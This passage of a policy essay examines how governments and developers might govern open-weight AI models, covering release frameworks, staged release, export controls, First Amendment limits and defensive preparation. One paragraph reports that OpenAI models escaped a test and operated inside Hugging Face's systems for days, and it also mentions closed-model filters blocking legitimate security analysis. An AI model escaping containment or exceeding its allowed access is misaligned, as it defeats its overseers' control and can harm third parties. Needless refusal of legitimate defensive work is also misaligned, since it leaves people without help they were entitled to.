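The answer can depend heavily on the baseline. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open one, five releases that each raise the gang's success rate by four points would take it from 10 to 30 per cent, though each would look minor. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A developer could also compare each release with the open models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

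They suggest a different baseline, in which the thoroughness of a review depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, models level with them would get standard tests, and models well below them would get a lighter review. This is practical, but the best closed models keep improving. By December, newer closed models had overtaken Mythos 5, which left K3.1 Pro behind the frontier again but made the clinic no safer. The gang still couldn't use the newer models without an operator watching, so those models are a poor guide to what the gang could have done without K3.1 Pro.

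### When an open-weight developer decides for itself

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 is unusual because Z.AI makes frontier open-weight models and would have to follow it. Its yellow lines (warning signs) and red lines (unacceptable outcomes) come from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The newer framework discusses how those lines should move when a developer plans to publish the weights.

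Tse and colleagues estimate the danger along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where the model runs and under what controls. For a published model this could be anywhere, with no controls.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including the four groups of attackers and plain human error.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, meaning those that decide whether a particular harm can happen at all.
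- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb, so the same weights could be too dangerous to publish in March but acceptable in September if hospitals and software companies have used the time to prepare. Open release can also add to resilience by giving defenders better tools, but only if they adapt faster than attackers.

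Publishing the weights makes the first two dimensions worse, so the framework allows less capability in an open release than in a closed one. If the limit for a closed model were a score of 60 on some test, the limit for an open one might be 45. Those numbers are invented, because the framework doesn't specify how much lower the limit should be. It also has no formula for combining the dimensions and calls for a "holistic judgment".

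The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights, provided that even maliciously altered versions pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

Under the framework, the developer judges how well society could cope, picks the zone and chooses the method of release, and no outsider can overrule it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company that earns money and reputation by publishing models has an obvious reason to place its own model in the green zone, although Z.AI did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for a time. The framework also doesn't specify who is responsible when someone alters a model to do harm. It doesn't cover loss of control over AI systems, because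 Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse.

The American programme has the government test models but leaves out open ones, while the Chinese programme covers open models but lets the company judge its own model. The EU's AI Act comes closer to filling both gaps, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them whether or not they publish the weights.

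### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first giving access to a few vetted testers, then selling access through its own service, and finally publishing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It can change its mind at any stage before the last, and waiting doesn't rule out publishing later.

Wider use reveals faults that a small test misses. If a fault appears once in N uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in k uses is

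1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, twenty testers making 100 requests each have about a 2 per cent chance between them of seeing it. The chance that it appears during half a million uses of a public service is over 99 per cent. Someone also has to recognise the fault, as OpenAI's users did within two days of GPT-4o starting to flatter them.

A developer learns much less about deliberate misuse from hosted access. It can watch people try to get around its filters, which shows what some of them want. But offenders who avoid services that keep records, like those on the forums that the Internet Watch Foundation studied, will wait for the weights. Customers of a hosted service also usually can't retrain the model in arbitrary ways, so the developer has to try that itself or give the weights to a few outside auditors. Each auditor could leak them, but even with five auditors,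 a leak is much less likely than copying after a public upload.

The stages also have to be long enough for someone to act on the results. The UK AI Security Institute published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly five weeks after the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights, too late to affect the release decision.

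## What can governments still control once weights are public?

No government can recall published weights, but people still need somewhere to download them and a machine that can run them. Governments can give orders to the companies that supply the hosting and hardware, though any such order also affects people who were using the model lawfully.

| Point of control | Who a government can compel | Who escapes | Lawful use lost |
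|---|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Hosting companies in its territory | People who already have the files, or get them over BitTorrent or from a foreign site | Research, and products that small firms build on the model |
| Cloud computing | Companies that rent out chips or run the model for customers | People with their own hardware or a host abroad | Use by firms that can't afford a server |
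| Chips | Chip makers, exporters and large data centres | Owners of existing chips, smugglers, and anyone whose model fits on a PC | Scientific and business computing unrelated to the model |
| Commercial users | Registered businesses, public agencies and their contractors | Criminals and private individuals | Cheap models that keep data in-house, like the clinic's |
| Cross-border transfer | Developers and cloud companies in the exporting country | Developers elsewhere, and anyone with a published file | Work with foreign customers and colleagues |

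A model's size largely determines which of these controls matter. Most people who wanted to misuse Kimi K3 at full quality would have to rent a large server, and a cloud company could refuse to rent them one. But the image models behind most sexual deepfakes run on a home computer, so once someone has downloaded one, governments have no supplier to put pressure on.

If a government ordered cloud companies such as Amazon or Google to stop selling access to a named model, they could do so quickly. It would be much harder for them to notice that a customer had rented a bare machine and loaded the same weights under another name. Checking customers' identities would help the police trace an attack afterwards, but it wouldn't show which model a customer is running.

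Chip controls limit how many large models a country's companies can train and run. American policy on them has been inconsistent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), officials reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in January 2026, just as Congress was becoming more interested in restricting cloud access to advanced chips. Chip controls may even encourage open release. Webster points out that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their customers while training the next model, and that publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware to run the current one.

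A government has the most direct control over its own computers. Last December's US defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. Restricting private companies is a bigger step. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese AI companies that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List restricts what American firms may send to a listed company. Listing Moonshot could reduce its access to chips and software, but wouldn't by itself stop an American clinic from running Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the list doesn't restrict what comes into the country.

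### Export controls in three cases

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign employee, the rules treat that as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country, even though nothing has left the United States. But the rules do not cover published software and information. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far worse on digital goods than on physical ones.

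#### The American rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration created a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not for published weights. The requirement covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including those used for fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

Publishing one model could also remove the licence requirement for unpublished ones. According to the National Law Review, the rule exempted every model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported closed models trained with fewer operations without a licence. A company that trained an open model further and kept the result private needed a licence only if the extra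 training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the largest open model's total, whichever was higher. In this example, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

The reasoning was sensible enough, since restricting a file achieves little when anyone can download something as good. But it meant that foreign developers could partly determine the scope of an American control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

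#### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a confidential letter. The letter required a licence before any export of Fable 5, or of the more restricted Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials were worried about a reported jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

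According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Americans lost access too, although the letter did not cover them.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users sent text and got text back, but never received its weights or code. BIS had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country.

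The government's best answer is that a model's outputs can help someone build a rival, a process called distillation. The essay replies that the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from one to something like its source code. This comparison seems right for an ordinary customer, who takes away only a few answers, but it is less convincing for someone who collects millions of exchanges through false accounts. Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

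On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic later said it had tried the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models, which Aspen Digital interprets as indirect criticism of the ban.

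With one letter, the government took a service away from the whole world within a day, and it restored the service 18 days later. It had no such power over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released openly the day after the directive, as Lawfare notes. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

#### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is nearly the reverse of the June directive, which targeted access. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until a final list takes effect,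 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 should stay free to copy. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which would let officials refuse a release before the upload. Officials already had that power, according to Webster, who wrote in August that Beijing could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights and had evidently not found the risk of recent models unacceptable. Licensing would make officials consider whether the risk is acceptable for each restricted model.

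#### Why published files stay outside

None of the three measures applied to weights that were already public, mostly for practical reasons. A closed service has an operator who can obey an order. Tech Policy Press observes that a closed model's weights stay on American territory and only access crosses the border, while open weights have escaped licensing because nobody can contain them after publication.

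Someone who holds a model's weights can do far more harm than a customer who only sees its outputs, as Just Security notes, yet the government cut off Fable's customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would have a similar gap. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow or shut them down, but no developer can do that to a copy on someone else's machine.

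Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but he argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places that many people have to pass through and can't easily get around. Advanced chips fit that description best, because few companies make them and the largest models run badly without them. Download sites fit it much less well, since anyone can set up another. The decision to publish is the tightest chokepoint, but only the government of the developer's country can use it, and only once.

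### Is a ban on a published model futile?

Tony Peng, a reporter on Chinese AI whom MacCarthy quotes, makes the usual objection that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The weights spread around the world within minutes, so bad actors abroad would still download them. Just Security also expects export controls on open models to be porous.

MacCarthy thinks banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, and wants a ban only on those that fail a safety assessment. He compares the objection that people could still get a banned model to the saying that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many countries, he says, have banned guns anyway and become safer. In his view a dangerous model would also be harder to get than critics assume, because most people rely on sites like Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, which are subject to American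 law. He thinks a ban would push the model underground, where ordinary users wouldn't bother to look for it.

The gun comparison is weak because nobody can copy a gun for free. Illegal images, another of his examples, are a better comparison. Police have never eliminated them, but few people come across them by accident, and anyone who keeps them risks prison.

There is some evidence on altered models too. About 5,000 models of real people reappeared on Hugging Face after Civitai's ban, a small part of Civitai's "Celebrity" collection. The rest had not obviously moved there, although some may be on sites that nobody has searched. Meta's takedown notices for LLaMA, however, didn't stop hobbyists who were keen to have it.

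So a ban probably reduces use, but how much it reduces harm depends on who causes the harm. If 10,000 people would each do one unit of damage with a model, and the ban discourages 70 per cent of them, total harm falls by 70 per cent. But if there is also a skilled group that would do 20,000 units of damage and ignores the ban, the total falls only from 30,000 to 23,000, or by 23 per cent. MacCarthy's reply is therefore strong for sexual deepfakes, which many people make with little effort. It is much weaker for an attack on a power grid, where the people who could do the most damage are also the most willing to look for a torrent.

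The harm the ban does also depends on what the model is useful for. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test got into Hugging Face's systems and were active there for about two and a half days. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the models' filters blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Uren describes how staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. It processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days, and no sensitive data left the company. A ban on GLM-5.2 would have slowed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack.

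An exemption for security teams could preserve some of this, but someone would have to check who qualifies. A company under attack can't wait for approval, so it would need to have the model ready beforehand.

MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily regulate facilities and users abroad, so he proposes cooperation with other countries, above all China. He suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model, open or closed, in the United States, which would give Chinese developers and officials a reason to negotiate. That might influence companies that want American customers, but it wouldn't affect weights they had already published.

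### Does the First Amendment protect publishing weights?

An American ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they publish. No court has settled whether model weights count as speech.

The nearest precedents are about computer code, and the courts reached different conclusions. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export licence. The court later withdrew that opinion so more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

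Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers a bill to stop developers from releasing models they can't certify as reasonably safe. It argues that the bill restricts weights because of the dangerous abilities they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code.

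One argument against restricting releases is that they can be part of a scientific exchange, in which researchers publish altered weights to demonstrate a finding and others study them to check it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, judge that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind models but not the weights, though they still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

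In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections built in, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The classic version comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to block a film, to go to court itself and prove its case.

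A weights regulator that worked this way might have 30 days to test a model against published criteria, after which the developer could publish the weights unless a judge agreed to block the release. The June directive fell far short of this standard. It was a secret letter that arrived without warning and had no published test that a model could pass. With these protections, the regulator would act somewhat more slowly and less secretly, but a court would be less likely to strike down the whole system later.

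A ban on downloading Chinese models raises a slightly different First Amendment problem. Moonshot, as a foreign company in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights there, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. In another 1965 case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. These protections would not stop the government from restricting chips, which are not considered speech.

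### Preparing for copies that nobody can recall

Some protections work no matter who has a copy of the model. If a clinic fixes a flaw in its network, no copy can use that flaw against it, even one whose safeguards have been removed. These protections have to be in place before the capability lag ends.

So far, defenders have been much better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May 2026, scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects under Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of them as serious, and Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

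The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen to under a day. Meanwhile, the median time organisations take to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to be using has risen from 32 days to 43.

A volunteer who already has hundreds of unread reports would gain little from a better flaw-finding model, and more from people who can check whether a reported flaw is real, write the fix and test it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has told federal agencies which flaws to fix first, based on whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do. In July the administration also announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of flaws. Aspen Digital says it is unclear how Gold Eagle will check fixes or help organisations that can't afford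 to install them. It wants the government to give the operators of critical infrastructure AI tools, including open models, along with training and people who can judge the results.

A biological attacker needs physical material as well as advice, and defenders can use this. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who is buying. These checks work the same way whichever model the customer consulted, and whether or not that model still refuses harmful requests. Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't, split an order between several companies, or make short pieces of DNA on a machine in their own laboratory.

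AI can also help people get past the screening. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Missing the other 3 per cent is a weakness, but a DNA company only has to install the update once to screen every later order with it.
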